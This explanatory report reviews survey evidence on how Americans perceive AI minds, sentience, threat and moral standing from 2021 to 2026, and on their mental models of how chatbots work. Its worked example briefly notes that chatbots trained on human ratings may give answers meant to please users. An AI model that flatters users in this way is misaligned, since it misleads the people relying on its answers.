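| Cognitive–relational | Maintaining human-safe goals (0.87), being rational (0.85), being friendly (0.85), thinking analytically (0.79), upholding human values (0.73), understanding human values (0.72), situational awareness (0.66), controlling themselves (0.50) |
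| Self-direction | Seeking power (0.86), having their own motivations (0.85), deciding their own goals (0.74) |
| Affective–experiential | Having feelings (0.67), experiencing emotions (0.64) |

Self-awareness belonged almost equally to the first two groups, with loadings of 0.39 and 0.38.

Feelings and emotions formed their own group, as the division into agency and experience would predict, but agency split in two. People who thought a language model was good at reasoning also tended to think it friendly and safe, but these views did little to predict whether they thought it had aims of its own. Analytical thought also had a loading of −0.31 on the affective group. Among people who otherwise gave similar answers, those who saw more analysis in a language model tended to see less feeling in it, which resembles the familiar picture of a cold, calculating machine.

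Both agency sliders in the main waves, analytical thought and rationality, belong to the first group, so the main waves cannot show whether Americans have become more likely to think that AI sets its own goals or seeks power. That question matters more now that companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The lower ratings for language models also make the later trend harder to interpret. Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026, US adults most often thought of chatbots when they thought of AI, while about one in ten thought first of robots and science fiction. There is no matching figure from 2021, but chatbots are very unlikely to have come first then. If more people now picture ChatGPT and fewer picture an android when they read "robots/AIs", then even with identical survey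 wording, ratings could have fallen without anybody changing their mind about either machine, or stayed level while people's opinion of chatbots rose.

### More threat, less moral concern

Perceived threat from AI changed much more than mind perception did. The AIMS survey measures perceived threat with three statements: "Robots/AIs may be harmful to me personally", "…to people in the USA" and "…to future generations of people". In 2021 most respondents already saw a threat to the country and to future generations, while fewer saw a threat to themselves. The average score across the three statements was among the nine results that had risen significantly by 2023, and the institute reports that worry about all three kinds of harm was higher in 2026 than in 2021.

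Gault, writing for the technology site 404 Media, describes 69% in 2021 and 82% in 2026 as the share who believed that "sentient machines will be harmful to humans". These figures appear to be answers to the statement about future generations, which uses "may" rather than "will" and does not mention sentience. A person who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI will harm their grandchildren can agree that it may, but would disagree that it will. The 13-point rise is still well beyond the margin of error, which is a little over 3 points for a change of this kind, so more Americans regarded harm as a real possibility in 2026 than in 2021.

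Over the same five years, Americans became less willing to grant moral standing to AIs that can feel. The share who agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect fell from 75% in 2021 to 71% in 2023 and 64% in 2026. Support for developing welfare standards to protect sentient AIs fell from 59% in 2021 to 51% in 2026. In 2021, 48% agreed that sentient AIs deserve a place in the "moral circle", the set of beings whose interests count. According to Gault, 37% did in 2026. Each of these drops is too large to be sampling error.

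The researchers exclude people who chose "no opinion" when they calculate agreement, so the share of all adults who agree is somewhat lower than these figures. The statements are also about sentient AIs, so a respondent who has decided that today's chatbots feel nothing has no logical reason to lower their answer. Unless people overlooked the word "sentient", they have become less generous towards a machine that can feel, if one were to exist.

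Janet Pauketat, who leads the survey, writes in the institute's *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) that moral concern for AI welfare rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. Agreement about respect nevertheless fell in that period. Both can be true because the survey measures concern in two ways. People rate their moral concern for 11 specific kinds of AI, and they also respond to general principles and policies for sentient AIs. The ratings for specific kinds of AI tended to rise in 2023, and the increase for animal-like companion robots was statistically significant. Support for the general principles and policies slipped, but the decline in 2023 was not significant.

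People also felt less socially connected to AI by 2026. The survey measures this with pictures showing different degrees of overlap between AIs and humans, a method borrowed from research on how close people feel to other social groups. The institute notes that ratings for emotions and feelings fell alongside social connection, but this doesn't show that one decline caused the other.

### Other surveys that span 2022

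Few other researchers asked the public about AI in the same way before and after ChatGPT's release. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run, comparable data on the subject are rare. Most of the other existing data cover worry about AI or views of its intelligence, and none track beliefs about whether AI has feelings as the AIMS survey does.

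Pew Research Center (2026) has asked US adults six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, and was 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Pew worded the question differently in 2021, but the jump in concern came between the December 2022 and August 2023 surveys, which used the same wording.

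The December 2022 survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, before most people had tried it or heard much about it, so its results make a good second baseline. Concern then rose within at most eight months. Pew uses a probability-based panel, whereas the AIMS samples consist of volunteers, but both show that Americans became more worried about AI between 2021 and 2023. Only the Pew series shows that concern then stayed flat for three years, while AI changed a great deal.

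A second comparison is more relevant to minds but is much weaker evidence. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compares surveys of about 500 American adults in March 2021 and another 500 in April 2023 on artificial general intelligence, meaning a computer system that can think like a human. In 2023, people agreed more strongly that such a system was possible and disagreed more strongly that it should have the same rights as a human being. They mildly favoured building one in both years, with no significant change.

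Like the AIMS trends, these results show people crediting AI with more ability and less moral standing. However, *The Changing Perception Of Generative AI* reports that Google closed its survey service in late 2022, so Jones and Skiena had to recruit respondents for the second survey through Prolific. An announcement from Stony Brook University (2024), where both of them work, calls the two samples random and representative, but people on Prolific are volunteers, and their views on AI differ from those of other Americans. When Pauketat and colleagues gave the 2024 AIMS questions to both a Prolific sample and their usual one, 41% of the Prolific volunteers thought sentient AI was possible, compared with 35% of the usual sample, and the volunteers also showed less moral concern for AIs. The move to Prolific could therefore have produced both of the changes Jones and Skiena found, without any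 shift in public opinion.

The most suggestive result on agency comes from YouGov, a polling company that also relies on volunteers. A YouGov article (2026) links to its finding that the share of Americans who consider computers smarter than humans has doubled since 2022, though it could still be a minority. If the finding is right, belief in machine intelligence grew strongly while belief in machine feelings did not change. Unlike the AIMS sliders, however, this question required respondents to compare computers with people. Someone could have rated AI at 65 for analytical thought in both 2021 and 2026, but decided in between that 65 was now enough to beat most humans.

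## How many people think chatbots are conscious, and why do surveys disagree?

In 2024, psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming published a survey in which 67% of 300 US residents thought there was at least some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious. The Sentience Institute has found that under a fifth of US adults think any existing AI is sentient, and that share barely changed between 2021 and 2026.

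Most of the gap comes from which answers the researchers counted, not from what the two questions asked about. Consciousness is a broader idea than sentience, which might raise the figure for ChatGPT a little. But "any robots/AIs that currently exist" covers far more machines than ChatGPT does, which should raise the AIMS figure.

### Any rating above 1

Colombatto and Fleming asked people to rate ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). They counted every rating above 1 as attributing some possibility of consciousness. A third of the participants chose 1, so the headline figure was two-thirds. This rule counts a person who chooses 2 because nothing is certain the same as a person who chooses 100.

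A later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), gives a better idea of how the ratings spread. It put the same question to 410 US adults on Prolific in July and August 2024. 43% chose 1 and 57% chose a higher rating, but the median was 6 and the mean was 21.5. The share of people counted as thinking chatbots are conscious therefore depends heavily on which rating is used as the cutoff.

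| Rating that counts as seeing consciousness in ChatGPT | Share of the 410 participants |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | 57% |
| Above 6 | Half at most |
| Above 50 | About 40% at most |

The last figure is an upper limit calculated from the mean and the median. The share could reach 40% only if everybody above the midpoint had chosen exactly 51, so the true share was probably a good deal lower. The half of the participants who gave the higher ratings averaged only about 42, which is still on the sceptical side of the scale. The same data would also support the headline that at least six in ten Americans on Prolific either lean towards thinking ChatGPT is not conscious or have no leaning.

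Descriptions of the 67% figure became stronger as it spread. The University of Waterloo announced that two-thirds of those surveyed thought AI tools had "some degree of consciousness", and quoted Colombatto as saying that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality." Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* opened with the claim that most people believe language models have conscious experiences "just like humans".

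A number on a scale is also harder to interpret than a sentence, because it can express either how likely a chatbot is to be conscious or how conscious it is. One person may think there is a 5% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, another may feel sure that it is very dimly conscious, and both might choose 5. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) draws a general distinction between an outward attribution, such as the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious", and the attitude behind it, which may differ from one person to the next even when the words are the same.

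Colombatto and colleagues also asked participants how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, from planning and reasoning to guilt and relief. The ten related to intelligence averaged 59 out of 100, and the ten related to experience averaged 12. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious tended to give it higher ratings for experience, and the link with intelligence was much weaker. This suggests that people who call a chatbot conscious mainly mean that it feels things, and few participants rated ChatGPT's feelings highly.

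The same counting rule produced an even higher figure in Poland. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, 1,736 members of a nationwide online panel rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and 74% chose a score above 1, which counted as attributing at least minimal consciousness to it. This is good evidence that the American result was not due to one small sample, and that most people avoid the lowest score on a 100-point scale. But because the Polish figure uses the same cut-off, it adds no support to the stronger claim that most people believe ChatGPT is conscious.

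### AI researchers and the public

Asking people for a probability makes the meaning of a low number clearer. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers for probabilities, and reported the results in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They defined subjective experience as seeing, hearing or feeling things, including pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view. This broad definition may have raised the estimates, since people had long been willing to say that robots can see. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a question focused on pleasure and pain might draw more sceptical answers.

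Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI with subjective experience would exist by a fixed date. Respondents in both samples also answered questions about what developers and governments should do.

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability that such AI existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Median probability that it will exist by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Median probability that it will exist by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
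| Median probability that it will never exist | 10% | 25% |
| Agree that developers should never build it | 17% | 41% |
| Agree that governments should regulate it now | 41% | 66% |
| Agree that it would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 46% | 59% |

The two groups gave similar forecasts of when such an AI would probably appear, with no significant difference between them. Other respondents instead named the year in which the probability would reach 50%. The median answer was 2050 in both groups, but this version of the question had no "never" option, which probably made the dates too early.

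These results weaken the common claim that the public is credulous and experts are sceptical. A median of 1% means that at least half of the AI researchers who answered the question gave a probability of 1% or more, so at least half would count as attributing consciousness if "some possibility" were enough. In both groups, a minority gave high probabilities, which raised the mean far above the median, to 12% for the researchers and 16% for the public. The public's 16% is an average of probabilities, whereas the similar AIMS figure is the share of people who say that AI is sentient.

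The groups differed more clearly about what a machine could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no task on the list that most of the AI researchers thought required it. A person who holds the public's view could react to a chatbot that gives good counselling by deciding that it must feel something, or by denying that it is really counselling anybody.

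The public was also more cautious about policy, but not on every point. Only 31% wanted governments to ban AI with subjective experience, while 41% opposed a ban. The two groups had similar views on ethics. Large majorities of both thought such an AI should be accountable for its actions, and both gave the least support to granting it autonomy or civil and political rights such as voting. Neither group required certainty before showing an AI any moral consideration, and the median confidence required was 67% for the public and 65% for the researchers.

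The AI researchers had published at leading machine-learning venues in 2022. They know how the systems work, but most have no special training in the study of consciousness. Only 6% of those who received the invitation took part. The email mentioned AI but not subjective experience, so it is less likely that they took part because of an interest in conscious machines. The members of the public were recruited through Prolific.

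People also seem much more doubtful when they judge a particular machine than when they forecast. In the experiments in *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, 3,455 participants imagined meeting future AI systems indistinguishable from humans in behaviour, appearance and function. On average, they rated these systems about as conscious as an ant and far less so than a chimpanzee. Ratings rose when experts vouched for the system's consciousness, when the participant formed an emotional bond with it, when it had a body, and when it was an exact digital copy of a human brain. They rose most when the AI had started out as a human and changed gradually while keeping its memories.

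That average is compatible with a 60% chance of conscious AI by 2100. A forecast covers anything people might build in three-quarters of a century, including copies of brains, while each participant in the experiments judged one system. The average also doesn't show that many people gave the most advanced systems very low ratings and many others gave them very high ones.

### Two samples in the same two months

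The choice of respondents can affect a survey's results as much as its questions do. In November and December 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,099 US adults from their usual commercial panels, which they call the Ipsos sample, and to 1,510 from Prolific. For the Prolific group, they used the site's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and politics. The two groups' answers still differed significantly on 82% of the items, including whether any existing robot or AI is sentient.

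| Does any sentient robot or AI exist? | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 11% |
| No | 45% | 64% |
| Not sure | 38% | 25% |

The Prolific volunteers were more liberal, less religious and far more familiar with AI than the Ipsos sample. Among the volunteers, 64% had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of Ipsos respondents. These differences may explain the gap, and researchers might be able to correct for them.

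Pauketat and colleagues compared the Ipsos and Prolific samples using Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part explained by measured differences, such as age or income, and an unexplained part. They applied it to indices built from several questions, including the mind perception index, on which the Ipsos sample averaged 45.6 and the Prolific sample 40.6. People with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, and the Prolific volunteers had more exposure. Based on the measured characteristics alone, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2 points higher than the Ipsos sample, but it scored 5 points lower. Something the researchers did not measure made the Prolific volunteers more sceptical, so reweighting a Prolific sample by age, politics or experience would not make it match the Ipsos one.

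Pauketat and colleagues treat the Ipsos figures as the better guide to the country because that sample matched the census on more characteristics. This is less certain for a belief that only a minority holds. Both groups were volunteers, and Pew found that opt-in samples include some people who habitually answer "yes". Even a few of them would raise a figure of 17%. Prolific volunteers may read questions more carefully, since they need good ratings to get more work. The true share of Americans who would say "yes" could be closer to 11%.

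It is risky to infer a trend from small studies done in different years, because they may have recruited participants through different suppliers. In 2024, the share of people who said that sentient AI exists was six points lower on Prolific than on the usual panels in the same two months, while the usual panels' share had changed by only one point in three years. Comparing the 18% from 2021 with Prolific's 11% from 2024 would suggest that belief in sentient AI had fallen by more than a third, but nearly all of that drop would come from the change of supplier.

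The two surveys about ChatGPT are an example of this problem. The share of participants who rated it above 1 fell from 67% to 57% in 13 months. With samples of 300 and 410, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 7 points, so a 10-point drop probably has another cause. Opinion may have shifted, since AIMS ratings of AI minds also fell between 2023 and 2024. But the later survey also included a quiz in which participants could take advice they believed came from ChatGPT.

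Colombatto and colleagues checked whether the quiz had made people more sceptical. It seems not to have, because people who rated ChatGPT's consciousness before the quiz gave it an average of 18.7, while those who rated it afterwards gave it 24.2. But the quiz may have lowered the share of people who gave a rating above 1, because it contained attention checks and the researchers dropped 82 people who failed too many of them. Someone who answers at random on a scale of 100 will rarely choose exactly 1, so removing careless participants lowers that share even if nobody's opinion has changed.

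However, the choice of sample supplier cannot explain the gap between 67% and 17%. Prolific volunteers were less likely than the Ipsos sample to say that sentient AI exists, but 57% of the Prolific volunteers in the ChatGPT study rated ChatGPT above 1. The difference in samples should therefore have narrowed the gap. That leaves the form of the question and the cut-off as the main causes.

### Country, age and use

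Differences between countries are real but poorly measured. *Cross-cultural perceptions of AI* describes a study of 2,470 people in Australia, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Views differed more between countries on how conscious AI is now than on how conscious it will become. Whether people thought AI was conscious now seemed to depend mostly on how much experience, or capacity to feel, they saw in it. For future AI, it seemed to depend mostly on agency, the ability to plan and act for itself. People may expect machines with agency to become conscious later, even if they see no feeling in them today.

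The largest international claim comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs online discussions and polls about AI in more than 70 countries. Its *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious* reports that 36.3% of "the global public" have felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The question combines two different experiences, so a user who felt that a chatbot had understood why they were upset could say "yes" without suspecting that it was conscious. Respondents could also say "yes" if they had ever had the feeling, even if they don't believe now that an AI is conscious.

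CIP also found that 93–100% of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed that AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness, compared with 19–22% in southern Europe. A gap of more than 70 points between neighbouring parts of the world is more likely to result from small or unusual groups of participants than from cultural differences, though cultures may well differ on this. The figures can't be used to rank countries without the number of participants in each region.

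Age, education and politics seem to make little difference. In exploratory analyses of the Polish survey, older and better-educated people were slightly more sceptical about ChatGPT, and people on the right attributed slightly more consciousness to it. The American decomposition showed similar patterns for age and politics. The Prolific sample had a larger share of young adults, which should have raised its mind perception score a little, and was more liberal, which should have lowered it a little. The political difference is the reverse of a 2007 finding that Republicans credited the robot Kismet with less agency than Democrats did, which is another reason not to make much of it.

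How often people use chatbots may matter more. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Colombatto told Imprint, a student newspaper at the University of Waterloo, that the researchers had expected the opposite, because frequent users might come to see it as a tool. The survey cannot show whether using ChatGPT leads people to think it is conscious or whether people who already think so use it more.

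In the AIMS data, too, people with more exposure to AI tend to see more mind in it. This is compatible with the comparison of Ipsos and Prolific, where the group that knew AI better was more sceptical. Prolific volunteers as a group see less mind in AI than other Americans do, but those with more exposure to AI may still see more than those with less. A company that surveys only its own users could therefore get a higher figure than a survey of the public, and one that recruits heavy internet users through Prolific could get a lower one.

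### Counting "not sure"

In the samples that best match the US population, about one adult in six says that some existing AI is sentient, fewer than half say that none is, and nearly two in five are not sure. Among Prolific volunteers, about one in nine says "yes", nearly two-thirds say "no", and a quarter are not sure.

How analysts treat respondents who are not sure can change the result more than anything that has happened since 2021. The figures below all come from the same question, asked in the same two months.

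| Treatment of "not sure" | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as a separate answer: share who say "yes" | 17% | 11% |
| Dropped: "yes" as a share of "yes" and "no" | 27% | 15% |
| Added to "yes": share who do not rule it out | 55% | 36% |

The Ipsos figure of 55% is close to the 57% who rated ChatGPT above 1 in 2024, but the two surveys measured overlapping rather than identical things. The fair comparison for the ChatGPT study is the Prolific column, where only 36% did not rule out sentient AI. The gap of about 20 points probably includes many people who would answer "no" to a direct question but would not choose the lowest number on a scale, and some who think ChatGPT may be conscious without being able to suffer or enjoy anything.

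"Not sure" is a reasonable answer to a question on which specialists disagree, and treating it as hidden belief or missing data misrepresents the people who give it. Some of them have probably considered the question and found the evidence inconclusive, while others have never thought about it or don't know what "sentient" means. Dreksler and colleagues note that people who have given a subject little thought may not answer consistently, so the answers of this large group could also change most easily.

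The evidence supports much less about countries other than the United States. Like the 57% and 67% from the American ChatGPT surveys, Poland's 74% is the share of people who declined to say that ChatGPT clearly has no conscious experiences. It doesn't show how many Poles would answer "yes" if asked whether ChatGPT is conscious.

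## What do people think a chatbot is, and how do they think it works?

Americans most often compare AI to a tool, a brain or a search engine. In a 2025 poll that offered four explanations of how AI answers a question, nearly half of respondents said that it looks up the answer. People can hold these beliefs without thinking that a chatbot feels anything.

When Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 what first comes to mind when they think of AI, chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% named them (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). These answers don't show what people think a chatbot is.

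### Twelve months of metaphors

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on that. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, skipping some months and collecting 12 months of data in total. They asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", and told participants there were no wrong answers. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers disabled pasting and discarded 276 responses that closely resembled ChatGPT's own, which left 11,790 metaphors.

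To group the metaphors, the researchers used a language model to convert each one into a list of 768 numbers, so that metaphors with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted about 80% of them into 50 groups. The researchers discussed these groups and merged them into 20, then added each leftover metaphor to the most similar group if it was close enough. Judging by the published counts, about a tenth of the metaphors fitted none of the 20.

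| Metaphor | Share | Words from one answer | Trend, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | "A calculator" | None clear |
| Brain | 10% | "an electronic brain" | None clear |
| Search engine | 9% | "a virtual detective" | Falling |
| Assistant | 8% | "a maid" | Rising |
| Robot | 8% | "Smart robots" | Rising |
| Computer | 7% | "computers making answers for you" | Falling |
| Teacher | 3% | "a trusted professor" | Rising |
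| Friend | 2% | "a know it all friend" | Rising |
| Thief | 0.5% | "a grave robber" | None clear |

The other eleven groups included a library, a genie, a mirror, a child and a god. Some answers could have gone into more than one group, such as Google pretending to be human or "an encyclopedia friend". Human-like metaphors did not always include feelings. One person who chose a brain said it operates without emotions, and one who chose a genius friend thought it had little emotional capacity.

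### Scoring human-likeness and warmth

Cheng and colleagues also wanted to measure how human each metaphor made AI sound. Cheng, in *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, a set of lecture slides, explains the method with the phrase "The AI understands". The researchers replace "The AI" with a blank and use a language model to estimate which pronoun belongs there:

score = log [P("he" or "she") ÷ P("it")]

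A score of 0 means a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely, and a score of 1 means the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely as "it". The metaphor study counted every metaphor that scored above 0 as human-like.

This score measures how a sentence is phrased, which can differ from what its writer believes. One sentence on the slides scores 1.9, meaning the human pronoun was nearly seven times as likely as "it", even though its writer says that large language models "don't actually think" and make elementary mistakes.

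To score metaphors for warmth and competence, the researchers measured how close each one's meaning was to 6,180 words that earlier work had linked to high or low levels of each trait. The method makes some odd mistakes, such as scoring "It grinds my gears" as warm and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave as cold. Averages over thousands of metaphors can still show a trend if the mistakes are about as common in every month.

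### More human-like, but not more competent

Over the collection period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. These are relative changes, so a rise from 30% of metaphors to 40%, for example, would be an increase of about a third. Participants compared AI more often to a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often to a computer, search engine or mirror.

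Cheng and colleagues call their sample nationally representative, but the average participant was 38 and about two-thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, so it was younger and much better educated than the country. The share of white participants also fell from 74% in the first month to between 56% and 64% from November 2023 onwards, and the share of women rose somewhat. Women and people of colour gave more human-like metaphors, so some of the increase could have come from these changes in the sample.

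That effect was probably small. If human-like metaphors rose from 30% to 40%, a 12-point fall in the white share could explain the whole increase only if people of colour were over 80 percentage points more likely than white people to choose a human-like metaphor. A change in some characteristic the researchers did not measure is harder to rule out.

The trend in metaphors need not conflict with the AIMS survey, in which average ratings of AI minds fell between 2023 and late 2024, because people can see a machine as an assistant or a teacher without believing that it feels anything. The metaphor data stop in August 2024, so they can't show whether the trend continued.

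Companies may have encouraged the change. *Comparing Design Metaphors and User-Driven Metaphors for Interaction Design* (2026) notes that as ChatGPT reached a more general audience, its "about" page began to present it as a "superassistant". The paper leaves open whether companies' metaphors influence users' metaphors or the other way round.

### Metaphors and trust

After giving their metaphor, participants rated how much they trusted AI, meaning whether they expected it to be accurate, safe and good for most people. They also rated how willing they were to adopt it, for example by relying on its information or sharing their feelings with it.

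Cheng and colleagues then tested how well they could predict these ratings. Demographics, the month and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups explained another 3%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence another 6%. For willingness to adopt AI, the three figures were 10%, 2% and 5%.

People who used AI more trusted it more, as did people whose metaphors suggested that AI was warm or competent. How human-like the metaphor was had a weaker link with trust. People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less, although only 57 people made the thief comparison. Each person answered only once, so the study can't show whether the metaphor leads to trust or the reverse. About four-fifths of the variation in trust remained unexplained, so a person's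 metaphor is a poor guide to how much they trust AI.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Lin (2026) explains how chatbots work in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to whichever token comes next in a huge collection of text. They then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers. This further training changes the same weights rather than just adding a filter to a finished model. The weights then stay fixed while people use the chatbot.

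When someone asks a question, the software around the model combines the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any web pages it has fetched. The model uses this to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Suppose after the words "The capital of Australia is", the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 5%. If the software always picks the most likely token, every user gets "Canberra". If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, about one user in 20 gets "Sydney", in a sentence that sounds just as confident. Companies can reduce such errors with more training, or by having the system search for sources and check its answer.

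### What people think happens

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults and published the data. Mishra (2026) analysed the answers in *How do people think AI works?*. Most respondents knew what chatbots are for, and 86% said that chatbots write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how AI produces the text.

| What AI does when it answers | Share | What is right about it | What is wrong or missing |
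|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Many chatbots can search the web, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text | The model composes the answer, even when it draws on pages from a search |
| Guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | This is how the model generates text | It leaves out the further training, the search and the other tools |
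| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Companies write standing instructions and train models to answer in a certain style | Nobody wrote the answer in advance |
| Passes on what a human in the background writes | 6% | People wrote much of the training text and rated sample answers | Nobody types the reply |

Using chatbots did not seem to teach people how chatbots work. When asked how they work, 27% of regular users chose prediction and 44% chose the database. Users were also no more likely than non-users to know that "hallucination" means that AI makes things up (49% against 52%, well within the margin of error).

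Some people were surely guessing, because the four shares add up to 100%, which leaves no one answering "not sure". If the 6% who chose the human writer were all guessing at random, about 6% would have guessed each of the other answers too, and only about 22% would have chosen prediction because they believed it. The database would still be the most popular answer by a wide margin.

Respondents did somewhat better when asked how AI learned to write. In Mishra's analysis, 39% said it read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users were more likely to say it read text. So a person can know that a model learned from text and still think it looks up each answer.

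The database was much more popular in this poll than in the metaphor study, where only about 14% compared AI to a search engine or a library. The form of the question probably explains much of the gap, since many people who compared AI to an assistant or a brain might also have chosen the database if asked to pick from four mechanisms. None of the 20 metaphor groups was about predicting words, although a few individual answers were.

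The belief that chatbots look things up has also become less wrong. ChatGPT gained a search function in October 2024 and can use it without being asked, according to a guide from Monmouth University. Google's search results now also include AI-written summaries. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries across 243 countries and found that these summaries spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025. People who read such a summary above a list of links have good reason to think that a search took place.

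The idea that a chatbot works by predicting text can also mislead people, if they conclude that it is "just autocomplete" and can't do anything difficult. Lin counts this as a misconception, because the way developers train a model does not determine how well it performs a task. Experts also rely on such shortcuts. Lin points to policies from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science that described language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" without naming a task that could test the claim.

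### The chatbot as an adviser

Many users treat a chatbot as an adviser, which reflects what they think it is for more than how they think it works. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,163 American users of language models. In the survey, 49% said a model had played a role in managing a medical condition, 34% in a career change and 29% in a major financial decision. The share who thought the models were smarter than themselves rose from 49% in early 2025 to 56%.

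In the earlier survey, by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 40% of users said that the model they used most acted, at least some of the time, as if it understood them. This answer describes the model's behaviour, so a user could give it while being sure that the model understood nothing.

Each of these mental models implies different expectations. Those below follow from the ideas themselves and are not survey results.

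| | Database | Predictor | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | A record is wrong or out of date | A likely-sounding answer happens to be false | It misremembered, or did not know |
| Bias | Somebody entered slanted information | The training text or the ratings were slanted | It has opinions or takes sides |
| Intent | None | None, though developers' choices shape the answers | It may want to help, please or deceive |
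| Control | Correct the record | Retrain the model, or add sources and checks | Instruct it, correct it or persuade it |

### One wrong answer, three explanations

Suppose Luis wants to return a coat 40 days after buying it. He asks a chatbot how long the shop allows for returns. The chatbot's answer is 60 days, but the real limit is 30.

If Luis thinks of the chatbot as a database, he will assume that the shop's entry is wrong. He may report the mistake and expect the company to fix it for everybody. He has little reason to doubt the chatbot's answers about other shops, because one wrong entry in a database is not evidence that the others are wrong. Mishra suggests that thinking of a chatbot as a database leads people to trust it too much. Luis's reasoning shows one way this could happen, although the poll did not test the link.

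Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a predictor will suspect that "60 days" was just a plausible returns period for a shop to have. They will expect the same problem wherever an exact detail matters, however confident the wording, and will check the shop's website. They could also take this too far and ignore a correct answer that came with a link to the policy.

If Luis thinks of the chatbot as an adviser, he may ask whether it is sure. The chatbot produces an apology and the correct figure, and Luis concludes that it has learned from its mistake. But its weights have not changed. The correction is part of that conversation, and the product may also save it in a separate memory for his account, but the next customer could still get the wrong figure, "60 days". Luis may also wonder whether the chatbot was trying to please him. This has some basis because developers train models on people's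 ratings, and people may give higher ratings to answers they like.

Thinking of a chatbot as an adviser also makes it harder to judge which answers to trust. A person who gives a fluent, detailed answer about returns policies usually knows something about them, but a chatbot can produce such an answer without having reliable information about them. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* argues that intuitions about human knowledge do not help people judge how reliable chatbots are.

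None of the three views explains every mistake best. If the chatbot searched the web and found an old copy of the shop's policy, the Luis who thinks of it as a database was right about the cause, even though the model wrote the answer itself.

### Several models at once

People can switch between these models. Fortune (2024) interviewed Jim Duggan, a business owner in Alabama who used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never trust a chatbot with questions about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," Duggan said, though he described grammar and words as something concrete. He seems to have treated ChatGPT as a capable writing assistant but an unreliable source on the election.

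Users may also combine two views of a chatbot in a single explanation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, some participants explained what a chatbot did in terms of human-like reasoning even though they recognised that it was a statistical system. The explanation they relied on influenced whether they blamed the chatbot, its designers or themselves.

How people think a chatbot works can also depend on the product. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people go through the steps of booking a hotel with both Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, then draw where their data went. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used Expedia, a separate company. Participants had simple and consistent models of the ChatGPT arrangement and more complicated ones of Gemini, which some saw as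 a representative of Google. They trusted the ChatGPT arrangement more, although people usually trust a company's own services more than outside ones. The study shows that the same person can think of two chatbots differently, but it had too few participants to show how common this is.

Pauketat and colleagues explain such shifts by noting that situations can cue particular mental models. They cite research in which people trusted automated decisions more when thinking about a specific field, such as public health, than when thinking about "AI" in general.

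How a company describes its chatbot can influence what people think it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment with videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. As the title indicates, presenting them as companions affected which mental capacities people thought the models had.

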